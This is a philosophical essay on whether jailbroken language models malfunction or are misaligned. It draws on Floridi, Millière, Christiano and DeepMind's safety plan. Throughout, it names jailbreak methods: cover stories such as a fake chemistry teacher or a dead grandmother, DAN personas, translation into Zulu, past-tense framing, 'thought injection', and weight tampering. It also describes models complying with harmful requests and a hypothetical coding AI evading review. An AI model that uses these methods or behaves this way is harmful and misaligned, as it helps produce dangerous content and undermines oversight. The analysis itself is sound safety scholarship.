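
de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, attack the argument at two assumptions, which they call "complete control" and "self-containedness". The argument treats software as a self-contained unit through which the engineer completely controls what the machine does. Only on that picture must every failure come from either the hardware or a design error. De Haas and Houkes reply that modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault in it reliably, so engineers don't have complete control. Software isn't self-contained either, because many people and intermediate steps are involved in creating and running it. A digital product can therefore perform badly without a hardware failure or a design error. In summarising the paper, Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025) adds that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed,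 why, or who could have anticipated it.

### A program that nobody wrote line by line

Complete control is even less plausible for a trained network. The developer writes the training program, chooses the examples and decides what to reward, but nobody writes the weights. A programmer can change the plus sign in the program that adds, but a language model has no line of code that makes it help anyone who claims to teach chemistry. The developer usually can't find the fault by reading the weights, so it trains the model again and tests whether that helped.

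A chatbot isn't self-contained either. Its answer depends on the model's weights, but also on the operator's instructions, any classifiers around the model and everything the user has typed so far. Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request and later grant it, even though nobody has changed anything.

One part of the argument still holds. Copies of a model's weights are as alike as copies of a word processor, so a cover story that works on one copy will work on the others about as often. If anything is wrong when a jailbreaking prompt works on a model, the fault is in the type, meaning the trained model that the developer released, rather than in one copy, as it would be with a single starter motor that has missing teeth.

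Floridi and colleagues would call this a design error. For Baker, that does not rule out malfunction, because defective design is one of its sources, along with poor materials and later damage. According to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), a paper about aims that AI systems pick up as means to other ends, an artefact can "malfunction relative to intention while still operating according to its actual structure". When a model writes out the poison-gas recipe, the computer has done every calculation correctly but produced something the developer tried to prevent.

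It therefore seems reasonable to say that a trained model can malfunction, if "the model" means the type rather than any single copy. De Haas and Houkes are right that a failure need not come from an identifiable mistake by the designer. Looking for a faulty copy is usually pointless, as Floridi and colleagues argue.

### Is refusing part of the model's job?

When a model gives someone a recipe for poison gas, it may be failing to perform its function, or it may be performing it in a harmful way. Floridi and colleagues consider the same question about their overheating camera. They prefer to say that the camera's function is to take pictures, and that not burning the photographer is a constraint on how it does so. An opponent could say that the function is to take pictures without burning anyone, which would make the camera dysfunctional. Floridi and colleagues reply that the list of things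 a camera shouldn't do is endless. It also shouldn't smell, smoke or interfere with other appliances, and a description of its function that covered all this would have to end with "and so on".

By the same reasoning, refusal looks like a constraint. People use a chatbot to get help, and the developer wants it to provide that help without helping poisoners. One sample definition in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes an assistant as a system that ought to perform administrative tasks for its user, and does not mention refusing any.

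However, the comparison with the camera is imperfect. An engineer can remove the heat and keep the picture, because the two are separate. The poison-gas recipe is the model's answer itself, not a by-product of it, and the skill at explaining chemistry that makes this answer dangerous is the same skill that is useful to students. Floridi and colleagues describe a misfunction as a side effect that is, at least in principle, unrelated to what the thing is for, and that description is hard to apply to the recipe.

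The problem becomes easier once we see that a constraint on the whole can be the function of a part. A water heater's function is to heat water, and not leaking gas is a constraint on how it does so, but keeping the gas in is the function of its seal. In the same way, helping people may be the function of the whole assistant, while refusing is the function of its trained disposition to refuse. When the supposed teacher gets the recipe, the disposition fails at its function and the assistant violates a constraint. A classifier whose only function is to block dangerous requests fails at that function when it lets one through.

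*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* also distinguishes malfunctioning from improper functioning, in which a system achieves its intended function through an unintended mechanism. Improper functioning may occur before anyone attempts a jailbreak. Suppose a model refuses the blunt request for poison gas only because the request contains certain words. The model is already functioning improperly, but the developer sees the right result and has no reason to worry. The model malfunctions when the chemistry teacher's story gets past that refusal.

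### Leaking seals and missing heat shields

A jailbreak can succeed because a safeguard failed, as with the heater's leaking seal, or because nobody built a safeguard for that kind of attack, as with the oven without a heat shield.

A classifier is the easiest case because it is a separate part that is either there or not. If a company has installed one to block questions about chemical weapons and the teacher's story gets past it, an existing safeguard has failed. If the company has only a classifier for computer viruses, the safeguard against chemical weapons questions is missing. A successful persona jailbreak will often be a failure of an existing safeguard, because developers have trained their models against familiar personas.

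Disguised requests are more often like the missing shield. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a phone app meant to block annoying calls from call centres. Its specification requires it to check each caller against a list of known numbers, so it lets the call through when a call centre rings from a new number. The app meets its specification, but the specification falls short of what people wanted. A developer is in a similar position if it trained its model to refuse dangerous requests in English and never considered a less common language.

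It can be hard to tell whether a trained model has a particular safeguard, because a network has no parts list to check, as an oven does. For example, refusal training in English may carry over to another language completely, partly or not at all. One rough test is to make a harmful request directly in that language, without a jailbreak. If the model nearly always refuses, it has a safeguard in that language, and a successful jailbreak has bypassed it. If the model usually complies, it has little safeguard in that language for a jailbreak to bypass.

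*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes these failures. It examines 283 reported cases in which AI systems or similar technology failed and caused harm. It lists "Missing Safety Features" as an engineering failure and "Failure under Adversarial Attacks" as a failure after release. The same jailbreak could fit both categories, since an attack after release may succeed because the engineers left out a safety feature.

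The comparison with the seal is imperfect because one heater's seal may leak while another's holds, whereas every copy of a model has the same weakness. A closer comparison would be a line of heaters that all left the factory with the same poor seal. Under the definitions of Floridi and colleagues, that is a type misfunction, like the oven. A jailbroken model seems to meet two of the three conditions for a type misfunction, because handing out weapon recipes is a reason not to use a model, and other models resist the same attacks better. The third condition, that using the model must *typically* have this effect, is doubtful. The model gives out the recipe only when someone tricks it, while the oven scorched floors during ordinary cooking.

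### Whether an attack is normal usage

Floridi and colleagues say that a misfunction is a harmful effect of normal usage. Baker similarly counts a failure as a malfunction only if a competent operator is trying to use the thing for its intended function, in the conditions it was designed for. A computer isn't malfunctioning just because a two-year-old can't get it to work. Someone who lies to a chatbot to get a weapon recipe is not trying to use its refusals for their intended function, so Baker's condition seems to rule out calling the result a malfunction.

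But the same reasoning would rule out calling any lock faulty for letting a burglar in, because burglars don't use locks to keep themselves out. The householder is the one using the lock, and the burglar is part of the conditions in which it has to work, as rain is for an umbrella. If a thing is specified to resist attack, an attack is a normal condition for it, and giving way is a failure in normal conditions.

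A company running a chatbot relies on the model's refusals as a householder relies on a lock, even when none of its staff are watching. Unlike a burglar, the person attacking a chatbot is also a customer, but so is someone who puts a metal washer in a vending machine. That person is misusing the machine, but the coin checker has still failed if it accepts the washer, because its purpose is to catch false coins.

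Forbidding jailbreaking in the terms of use doesn't make an adversary's prompt an abnormal condition for a safeguard, though a developer might argue that it does. Locks have to withstand burglars even though burglary is illegal. This point doesn't depend on what courts decide about misuse that a maker could foresee.

A kitchen knife used in a murder has met its specification, because nobody sells kitchen knives as able to resist their owners. Similarly, a language model that has only learned to predict text has not failed at anything it was supposed to do if it continues the opening of a poison-gas recipe. The comparison with a knife no longer holds after refusal training, because the developer has added resistance to some of its own users. A company that also trains its model on successful attacks, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, clearly expects more attacks.

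### How much resistance to expect

A front-door lock that gives way to explosives isn't faulty, because, like the missile for slow aircraft, it faced something it was never meant to handle. So the lock comparison implies that adversarial prompts in general are part of a model's normal conditions, but not that every successful jailbreak is a malfunction. Whether a jailbreak is a malfunction depends on how much resistance people can justifiably expect from the model.

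Franssen names promises as one basis for expectation. If a manufacturer promises that a safe will withstand a drill for fifteen minutes, buyers know how long to expect it to hold. A rule that a model should refuse to help with bombs, whatever the user wants, includes no such figure. Taken literally, it is a promise of unlimited resistance, which Anthropic doubts any company can currently provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that makers sometimes revise a specification that proves unattainable or too expensive. A developer could fairly do the same here if it tells its customers.

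Baker would not say that a perpetual motion machine malfunctions when it fails to work, because nothing could do what it is for. By the same reasoning, if no physically possible model could resist every attack, a model doesn't malfunction merely because some attack succeeds. It could still malfunction by failing to resist a particular attack that it could have resisted.

Franssen's other basis for expectation is testing. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Testers can try only some of the possible prompts. If a model resists a thousand cover stories, people can reasonably expect it to resist the next one of the same sort, but they have much less reason to expect it to resist a string of apparent nonsense found by a computer search.

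Comparing a model with similar products also helps, as it does with the dart gun. Floridi and colleagues warn against choosing the wrong products, since a broken dart gun looks fine next to other broken dart guns. If the chemistry teacher jailbreak worked on every model on the market, it would be a poor defence that a model was no worse than average. But models differ greatly in how hard they are to jailbreak, as FAR.AI's cost estimates showed. Buyers who know this can expect more than they could when every model was easy to jailbreak.

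A model's weakness is avoidable in the relevant sense only if the sturdier model is about as useful. A stronger lock isn't much of an improvement if its owner can hardly open it. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 had a milder drawback of this kind, as it blocked more harmless coding requests. But a developer can't refute the charge of malfunction just by pointing to such drawbacks, because some of the most resistant models are also among the most capable.

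By these standards, a leading model that gives out a poison-gas recipe because someone claims to be a teacher is malfunctioning. The trick is old, takes little effort and is easy to test for, and comparable models withstand much more than this. If specialists need weeks and a great deal of computing power to find a new attack, "malfunction" is probably too strong a word. Many jailbreaks fall between these two cases, and people who agree on all the facts about them may still disagree about whether the model is malfunctioning.

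### When someone alters the weights

A lock still works after a burglar picks it, but drilling destroys the mechanism. Checking whether the safeguard still works afterwards also separates a jailbreaking prompt from weight tampering. If someone opens a new conversation after a successful prompt and bluntly asks for poison gas, the model will usually refuse as before. After successful tampering, the altered copy will comply with anyone who asks.

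Tampering also makes the altered copy refuse less reliably than other copies of the same model, so it meets Floridi and colleagues' definition of dysfunction, as the starter motor with missing teeth does. Their argument about software copies doesn't prevent this, because it depends on the copies containing the same instructions, and these no longer do. The hardware is fine, and the difference comes from something a person later did to one copy, not from a mistake in the original design.

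This assumes that the altered copy is still a token of the original type. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) uses a test from the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas. Two artefacts of the same kind can count as the same, even if they are made of different materials, when their function, operating principle and configuration match. The altered model still works by predicting text, but its configuration has changed, and its function may have changed too. If someone removes the refusals in order to publish a model for people who don't want them, the result is arguably a new artefact that does what its new maker intended, even though it is a damaged copy by the original developer's standard.

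On either description, the change came after release, but the original design may still matter. Baker gives the example of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after its wing was damaged during launch. An investigator would want to know whether the design should have survived such damage, and we can also ask whether a model's refusals should have survived the jailbreak. A lock is badly designed if a burglar can remove it by undoing two screws on the outside, even if nobody can pick it.

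Outsiders can't directly alter a model's weights if the developer keeps them on its own computers, but anyone can alter published weights. What people can justifiably expect of a published model's refusals then depends on what the developer said. If it claimed that the refusals would survive further training, and a few hours of training remove them, the released model has failed to do something it was supposed to do. If it made no such claim, and no comparable published model resists tampering any better, people had little reason to expect the refusals to last.

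## Is it a failure of the model's goals?

People who call a jailbroken model misaligned often mean that it was pursuing the wrong goal, which is a stronger claim than that a safeguard failed. Whether the model that wrote out a poison-gas recipe for a supposed chemistry teacher was misaligned depends partly on the definition of the word, and researchers use at least three.

### Trying to do what someone wants

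In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined intent alignment as an AI system "trying to do what you want it to do". A system that isn't trying to do so is misaligned. His typical example is a system that works against humanity because it wants the distant future to contain a lot of paperclips.

Someone can try to do something and fail. A person who goes out for oat milk and comes back with soya milk because the cartons look alike was still trying to buy oat milk. So a harmful answer doesn't by itself show that a model is misaligned in Christiano's sense, because we would also have to know what the model was trying to do.

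We would also have to know who "you" refers to. Within a single answer, Christiano speaks of what "you" want, what "we" want and what humanity wants. The choice doesn't matter in the paperclip case, because nobody wants the paperclips, but it does in the chemistry teacher case. There the model was plainly aligned with the user, but whether it was also aligned with the developer depends on why it complied, which we can't tell from the transcript. It may have followed the developer's policy as well as it could but mistaken the user for a real teacher, in which case it tried to do what the developer wanted and failed. Or the developer's wishes may have stopped influencing it once the request sounded respectable, in which case it wasn't trying.

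The developer seems the more natural choice for whom the model should be aligned with, since the developer trained the refusals. But developers also want their models to please users, within limits, so a model that served only its users would look aligned with its developer in nearly every conversation. A jailbreak is one of the few situations that reveal whether a model serves its developer or only its users.

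### Knowingly causing harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. It sorts the dangers into four areas. In misuse, a user intentionally gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system "knowingly" causes harm that the developer didn't intend. Mistakes are harms the system causes without realising it, as when an AI running a power grid burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, with no single one at fault.

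The chemistry teacher case looks like misuse, and the plan lists resistance to jailbreaks among its defences against misuse. That classification leaves open whether the model is also misaligned, because Shah and colleagues group dangers by remedy and say that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

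That depends on the word "knowingly", which the plan uses very broadly. A model's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training. It counts if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it, even if the model can't put it into words. Even an "instinctive" bias counts. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings that the system has no information about. For example, if an AI jokes about death to someone at a funeral and has no information about where they are, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.

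The lie about being a teacher only weakly resembles the funeral case, even though nobody told the model that it was talking to a poisoner. Shah and colleagues don't count a harm as a mistake if the user asked for it or intended it. The resemblance is also weak if the developer's rule is to refuse such requests whatever users say about themselves. The answer would then be wrong even for a real teacher, and its cause would be inside the model, in the weight it gave to a claimed profession.

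Their plan also suggests that we could rule out misalignment if an overseer knew everything the system "knew" when it produced an answer, and rightly approved of the answer. No developer with the model's information about poison gas would approve of the recipe, so by this standard the case is probably both misuse and misalignment. The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026 might pass, since an overseer could well approve of fixing insecure code.

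### Breaking a norm

The philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, defines alignment "in strictly behavioral terms". A model is aligned to the extent that its behaviour follows suitable norms. He chose this definition to avoid deciding whether language models have beliefs, desires or intentions. Developers have largely settled on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the norms for chatbots. A harmless model, as he describes it, declines requests that could create opportunities for harm, whether or not the user intends any. The model therefore broke the norm by writing the recipe, whether or not the teacher's story was true.

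This definition is the easiest of the three to apply, but it is also the weakest. Calling a model misaligned in this sense is close to saying that it failed to do what it was supposed to do, which is to say that it malfunctioned. Anyone who agrees that a leading model malfunctions when it falls for the teacher's story has little reason to deny that it is misaligned in Millière's sense. The claim that training gave the model the wrong aim is more controversial.

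### The argument from cheap tricks

One way this could happen is through goal misgeneralisation, which Shah and colleagues say occurs when a system learns an unintended goal that fits its training data but leads to bad results in new situations. They imagine a coding system that earns reward whenever its changes go live. It learns to aim for getting changes accepted rather than writing good code. Once the developers trust it and supervise it less, it slips in a change that lets it publish later code without review.

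They contrast this with specification gaming, where the training itself rewards the wrong thing. If graders had given high marks to answers that gave teachers poison-gas recipes, a model that produced one would be doing what it was trained to do.

In February 2026, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* applied the idea of goal misgeneralisation to jailbreaks. The post challenged the view that alignment should be fairly easy because a capable model reads so much about human values that it will naturally adopt them. If that view were right, the post argued, the rule against helping people do obvious and serious harm should be among the easiest things to teach. The rule is simple, appears throughout the training text, and is reinforced by refusal training. No grader would mark a nerve-gas recipe as a good answer, so training rewarded the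 right behaviour. Companies also have strong commercial and legal reasons to make models follow the rule.

People still got models to break the rule by translating a request into Zulu, putting it in the past tense, wrapping it in computer code, filling the prompt with invented examples of compliance, or escalating over many turns. When developers blocked one trick, another appeared. A person who understood the rule would see that a nerve-gas recipe is dangerous in any language. Models trained on internet text presumably know this too, and the post held that they seem to know it even while jailbroken. It concluded that they had learned narrow substitutes for the rule.

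The argument is good for blatant requests and cheap tricks. Several rules can fit the same correct grades, and a change of language is the sort of change that would expose a narrow one. The argument gets weaker as the tricks get more expensive. The post reported that new models were jailbroken within a couple of days of release, but FAR.AI's cost estimates show that the most resistant models of 2026 are much harder to jailbreak. The post anticipated such progress and argued that success after years of trial and error wouldn't show that the problem was easy, although it would be weak evidence for the optimists. Part of the improvement may also come from classifiers around the models, which would leave the models' own goals unchanged.

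The most doubtful premise is that a jailbroken model knows better, and a transcript can't show whether it does. A model that recognises a blunt request for nerve gas may not recognise the same request in code. Several replies to the post take up this point in different ways.

### Lies that would excuse a decent person

One commenter compared jailbroken models with the boy in the novel *Ender's Game*, who destroys an alien planet in a battle that adults have told him is a simulation. Ender does something terrible without having terrible values. Another commenter thought the comparison failed because Ender believed something false, whereas the models seem to know they are doing something bad. If someone talks a man into murder without threats or rewards, and the man knows murder is wrong, we call the man unethical.

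The commenter who called the assistant gullible but still aligned cited a well-known jailbreak in which the user asks for the recipe for napalm as a bedtime story, told in the voice of a dead grandmother who used to recite it. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe by heart, so repeating it would do no further harm and might comfort a grieving person. The commenter took such jailbreaks as evidence of good values, because a model that had absorbed nothing of human morality would have no reason to comply when told a story about grief.

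We can test this defence by asking whether the model should have answered if the story were true. It clearly should have in one example from the same discussion, where someone's grandmother is having a heart attack, the car keys are lost, and the user asks how to start the car without them. The chemistry teacher's request fails the test, because a real teacher preparing a lesson on laboratory accidents needs to know which chemicals to keep apart, not how to produce a poison gas. The defence doesn't apply to requests in Zulu, requests in the past tense or strings of apparent nonsense, because they tell no story.

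The commenter replied that nonsense strings mostly come from automated searches, while people who jailbreak models by hand tend to use stories. That may be true, but the same commenter mentioned that a carefully tuned jailbreak often becomes much less effective when paraphrased, which is a bigger problem for the defence. Ordinary deception is less sensitive to wording, since a person who believes that the caller is a teacher will usually still believe it when the caller uses different words. So even when a jailbreak tells a false story, the model's acceptance of the story may not explain why it complied.

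Gullibility can also reflect a flaw in the model's goals. A pharmacist who hands out morphine to anyone with a sad story is being careless, and how careful people are about a danger depends partly on how much they care about it. A model usually can't check who is writing to it, which is a reason to give people the benefit of the doubt when the stakes are low and to refuse when a stranger asks for help making a weapon.

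### Comparing models with people

The early LessWrong post that described jailbreaks as misuse, *stop posting prompt injections on twitter and calling it “misalignment”*, relied heavily on the fact that con artists fool decent people. It also offered a less flattering defence of ChatGPT, guessing that OpenAI didn't really care whether the model could repeat old bomb-making manuals. On this guess, the company wanted to keep offensive text out of ordinary conversations, and when a user worked hard to extract some, it was obvious that the text was the user's idea. If so, there was little difference between what OpenAI wanted and what it got.

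A commenter objected that this could excuse anything, since we can always suppose that a model's makers secretly didn't mind. That is harder to believe today, because Anthropic accepted a classifier that blocks more innocent coding requests in order to stop one jailbreak, and a company that didn't care probably wouldn't do that.

Another commenter thought the comparison with people was too generous to chatbots. It would be very hard to convince a grandmother that she was in a video game and had to hit her neighbour with a colander, but it might be easy to convince a chatbot that controlled a colander-swinging machine. A con artist also gets only a few chances before the victim grows suspicious, while someone attacking a chatbot can stay anonymous and try a thousand stories in separate conversations, and the model will typically remember none of them.

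Because a model faces more attempts to trick it than a person does, it could fall for far more tricks without having worse values. For the same reason, it has to be much harder to fool than a person to be equally safe. The comparison with people therefore makes a successful trick weaker evidence that the model has bad aims, but it is not evidence that the aims are good.

### Which character is answering?

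A commenter on the February post raised a different objection, accepting that the answer was bad but denying that the assistant gave it. The commenter argued that only agents can be aligned or misaligned, and that a language model isn't an agent but a system that can simulate many agents, each with its own preferences. On this view, asking whether the model as a whole is aligned would be like asking whether the human race is left-handed. When a prompt gets the model to adopt the DAN ("Do Anything Now") persona, the assistant would still be aligned, but it would no longer be the one talking.

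In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, defend a similar picture and give evidence for it. They call the character that later training refines "the Assistant". They think we can sensibly talk about the Assistant's goals and values, as we do with a character in a novel, but that attributing goals to the network that produces the character is riskier.

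Some evidence for the persona account comes from models that researchers trained to write insecure code. Some of these models later expressed a desire to harm people, although nothing in the training mentioned this. On the persona account, this happens because someone who sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways. The broader change didn't occur when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, because following an instruction is weak evidence of what a character is like. Researchers have also found internal patterns that are active when a model processes text about sarcastic or secretive people. Artificially strengthening those patterns makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive too.

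Nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour this explains. Marks and colleagues describe two extremes. The network might be an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own purposes, or it might be more like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. In Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview, the researcher Owain Evans guesses that most sophisticated agency in models works through personas, though he thinks reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, may be an exception. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more sceptical and calls persona theory an incomplete model of how even current AI behaves.

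Andreoletti, who defended the February argument in the comments, agreed that it makes more sense to call characters aligned than networks, but replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. The optimists need it to be easy both to train an aligned character and to make that character so dominant that an attacker can't replace it. He took jailbreaks as strong evidence against the second and weak evidence against the first. The commenter largely conceded the point about dominance.

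This seems the right response. An assistant persona with good goals doesn't make a model safe if any user can replace it with another persona. The persona objection also covers only some jailbreaks. In the chemistry teacher case, the assistant itself answers. Even with DAN, the assistant may still be there, playing the part. If so, it is responsible for what it says as DAN, because a recipe for poison gas works just as well when a fictional character gives it.

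Still, "wrong goals" is a poor description of the failure raised in the objection. If persona framing does replace one character with another, the assistant's values may be exactly what the developer wanted, but the training didn't make the assistant hard to replace.

### Only a lack of robustness?

Changes too small for a person to see can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. The classifier is brittle, but nobody concludes that it has the wrong goals, and one could say the same about jailbroken models. The February post rejected this reply in a footnote, arguing that brittleness doesn't explain why a model would know the rule and break it anyway.

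Brittleness is a good description when a model fails to recognise what someone is asking for. Suppose a request about nerve gas is written in an unfamiliar code, and the model decodes and answers it without recognising the subject. The fault is then in its recognition, as with the image classifier. If the model recognises the danger and answers anyway, better recognition wouldn't have helped. Some jailbreaks may work the first way and others the second, and experimenters can try to find out which by measuring what the model recognises.

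Other commenters treated this as a question of degree. One said that jailbreaks show only that alignment is imperfect, and that we should ask how imperfect it is and in what circumstances. Another, disputing what a theorem by Wolf and colleagues proves, pointed out that every password-protected system has an input that opens it. Such an input is not a serious problem if it is hard enough to find. Measuring the degree of imperfection is a sensible way to judge how safe a model is, but it doesn't explain the failures that remain. A model with the right aims and poor recognition might be exactly as hard to jailbreak as one with good recognition and the wrong aims.

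A model can also be both brittle and misgeneralised. If it learned to refuse only requests in plain English, its refusals are brittle because the rule it learned is too narrow. It is more useful to distinguish a model with a stable but wrong aim from one with no stable aim in this area. A model that had learned to refuse whatever sounds disreputable would fail in a consistent pattern, complying with any respectable-sounding request however the user phrased it. If jailbreaks often stop working when someone paraphrases them, many models don't have a stable aim of this kind.

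### Conflicting norms and shallow training

Millière's diagnosis fits this sensitivity to wording better. He argues that the most effective and persistent jailbreaks exploit conflicts among the norms that developers train into their models. (He calls all jailbreaks "prompt injection.") Helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness when helping would cause harm. Honesty conflicts with harmlessness when the truth is dangerous, and with helpfulness when the user would prefer flattery or a simpler answer.

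An attacker can use these conflicts in two ways. One is to create a real conflict and get the model to resolve it wrongly. For example, a user might claim to be a student who badly needs practice for a school debate and ask for an unhedged speech in favour of something hateful. Even if the claim is true, helping the student conflicts with avoiding harm. The other way is to make one of the norms seem irrelevant, by setting the request in a bedtime story or giving the model a character who isn't bound by any rules. The supposed chemistry teacher uses the first method, since the value of education conflicts with the danger of the recipe.

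Millière thinks the models have the knowledge they need but don't weigh the competing considerations properly. He rejects the explanation that they simply don't notice when one of these stories is absurd. Many of the stories aren't absurd, he argues, and a model can usually say that a grandmother reciting napalm recipes is odd if someone asks it directly. He also says that a far-fetched story is generally not enough to make an attack work.

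To explain what weighing them would involve, he borrows the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between duties that each count for something and what we ought to do all things considered, which depends on comparing those duties in the circumstances. For example, we have a duty to keep promises, but if keeping one would mean failing to prevent a serious accident, the duty to prevent it is stronger. People often respond to such conflicts by intuition, but they can also stop, notice the conflict and overrule their first reaction.

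According to Millière, standard training gives models nothing like this second ability. It rewards particular responses to particular kinds of prompt. When a prompt triggers both the disposition to help and the disposition to refuse, the outcome depends on which the wording triggers more strongly. He calls such alignment shallow in two senses.

The training is shallow partly because it only makes dangerous abilities harder to reach. He cites research by Qi and colleagues which found that the training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answers to sensitive requests. Other researchers brought harmful behaviour back by training models further on a few malicious examples, or even on harmless ones. The training is also shallow because its lessons carry over to only some new requests. A model that has learned to refuse a request for a bomb will usually refuse a similar request for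 a missile, but it may not refuse when someone presents the request as material for an ethics class. Developers can and do train against each new attack, but he thinks they will always lag behind the attackers.

### Why people resist better

Con artists exploit the same conflicts in people. In one common scheme, a caller claims to be a colleague who will miss a deadline unless someone gives him access to a locked system. The employee wants to help but also has a duty to protect the system. Millière notes that such schemes work best on people who are stressed, busy or short of time, because they find it harder to stop and think. A careful employee asks what would happen if the caller were lying, and whether there is a safer way to help. Training makes such questions habitual, and Millière describes senior officials who handle national secrets as remarkably hard to manipulate.

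This answers the point about con artists better than the jokes about colanders do. People and models may fall for similar tricks for partly different reasons. A person who falls for one fails to use an ability that, on this account, the model lacks. But the comparison rests on general research about persuasion, not on a trial of the same attacks on people and models, so it doesn't show how large the difference is.

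### Models that reason before answering

Some newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which looks like the deliberation that Millière finds missing. He examined this possibility in early 2025, mainly with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and several of his attacks still worked. In some cases R1 wrote in its reasoning that it should check for safety concerns, then produced the harmful answer anyway.

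Reasoning also created new weaknesses. When he described a hostage who would die unless the model revealed how to make a weapon, R1 refused in its final answer but had already gone through the instructions in its visible reasoning. In another attack, which he calls "thought injection", the user asks the model to consider whether content would be acceptable before writing it. R1 concluded that it should refuse to write a hateful speech, then wrote it out one sentence at a time to assess each one.

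OpenAI's o1 did better than the older GPT-4o on StrongREJECT, a standard test of resistance to jailbreaks, but it still failed against 28% of attacks that used the most effective techniques. In a public competition, attackers succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o. Millière was more hopeful about deliberative alignment, a method in which OpenAI trains a model to reason about its written safety policies. In early results, this method reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals.

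These findings are old for this field, and the best-defended models of 2026 are far harder to jailbreak than R1 was. That doesn't refute the diagnosis. The improvement might come from better deliberation, as Millière would predict, or from classifiers or training on a longer list of attacks. R1's behaviour remains interesting because it seems to show a model mentioning a danger and then ignoring it, which is what the February argument needs. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, as Millière points out, so R1's remark about safety may have had no effect on what came next.

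### Objections to the diagnosis

One of three objections Millière considers is that researchers could harden a model by changing its internal workings directly, without teaching it to deliberate. He replies that such methods help somewhat, but attackers can get around them and they make models refuse many more harmless requests. They work by interrupting patterns associated with obvious harm, so they are poorly suited to requests whose harmfulness is hidden behind a good cause.

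The second objection is that people can deliberate and still fall for cons, so deliberation can't be enough. He accepts this but says people usually fall for cons when they don't stop to think. An AI system doesn't get tired or flustered, so we can aim for it to resist cons better than people do, just as we want self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers.

Finally, some jailbreaks don't involve conflicting norms. He agrees, and says these are generally easier to stop. For example, a separate classifier can spot strings of nonsense. He claims only that deliberation is important and perhaps necessary, not that it would solve everything.

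He makes a plausible case for persuasive reframing but doesn't prove that these attacks succeed because of the conflict of norms. A few successful prompts aren't enough to separate the effect of the conflict from the effect of length, unfamiliarity or a lucky phrase. A better test would keep the story and wording as similar as possible and vary only how strongly the two norms conflict.

If he is right, the model's *goals* are probably not at fault, since the developer wanted it to have all three norms. It resembles a well-meaning person with terrible judgement more than a person with bad intentions, and the remedy would be to teach it to weigh its norms, not to replace them. But someone's values, as we usually understand them, include how much weight they give to each of several good ends. A doctor who cares about both honesty and kindness, but always lies when a patient looks sad, has her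 priorities wrong. Similarly, a model that consistently put any user's convenience above preventing mass poisoning would have the wrong priorities, even if each norm was fine on its own.

### Whether a model needs goals

A commenter on the early misuse post argued that a jailbroken model can't be misaligned because it isn't acting as an agent. If someone uses a face-swapping program to make pornography, nobody calls the program misaligned. This objection is serious under Christiano's definition, which depends on what a system is trying to do. A system that isn't trying to do anything is neither aligned nor misaligned.

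The other two definitions don't require goals. Millière designed his to avoid the issue. Shah and colleagues are less clear, because a diagram in their plan gives "The AI is an adversary" as the main driver of misalignment, which suggests hostile purposes. But their first example is software that unfairly rejects loan applications from minority groups. Such software has no goals. It counts as misaligned because the harm comes from something inside it that its designers wouldn't endorse.

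People can call a jailbroken model misaligned without crediting it with goals, but the word then loses some of its usual implications. A system with a harmful goal may cause harm when nobody asks it to, and may hide what it is doing. Shah and colleagues worry most about such a system, one that pursues an unwanted long-term goal and deliberately undermines human control to achieve it. They wrote in 2025 that researchers had found examples of goal misgeneralisation but had not yet seen it produce long-term goals. A model that gives a recipe to someone claiming to be a teacher, then refuses the next person who asks bluntly, shows no sign of having such a goal.

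If a jailbroken model shows an aim, it is usually to satisfy the user. The developer gave the model that aim deliberately and tried to limit it. The case that the model's goals are wrong is therefore strongest when the model recognises the danger, no claim in the conversation would justify helping even if it were true, and the model complies however the user words the request.

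## What the user's wrongdoing settles and what it leaves open

A person who lies to a jailbroken model to get a recipe for poison gas does something wrong, whatever the model was aiming at. If the strong form of the misuse verdict is right, there is nothing else to explain. But "misuse" can mean using a thing in the wrong way or using it for a wrong purpose, and a case may involve only one of them.

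### Use plans

In *Technical Functions* (2010), the philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas base their theory of artefacts on what people do with them. They define using an artefact as carrying out a use plan, a series of deliberate actions with it that aims at some goal. The plan for a kettle is roughly to fill it with water, switch it on and wait. Designers produce use plans as well as objects, and pass the plans on through manuals, advertisements and sales staff.

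Use is proper if it follows a plan that the designers or the wider community accept, and improper if it doesn't. Improper use can still be sensible. A screwdriver is good for prising the lid off a tin of paint, though it wasn't made for that. Proper use can also serve a bad end. A burglar who uses a navigation app to get to an empty house enters the address and follows the directions, as the designers intended.

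People can use chatbots as the burglar uses the app. A fraudster might ask for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice and send it to people who owe nothing. Honest businesses make the same request every day, so the model has no reason to refuse, and it does its job well when it writes the reminder. The strong misuse verdict is right about this case, but the case isn't a jailbreak, because the fraudster didn't have to get past any safeguards.

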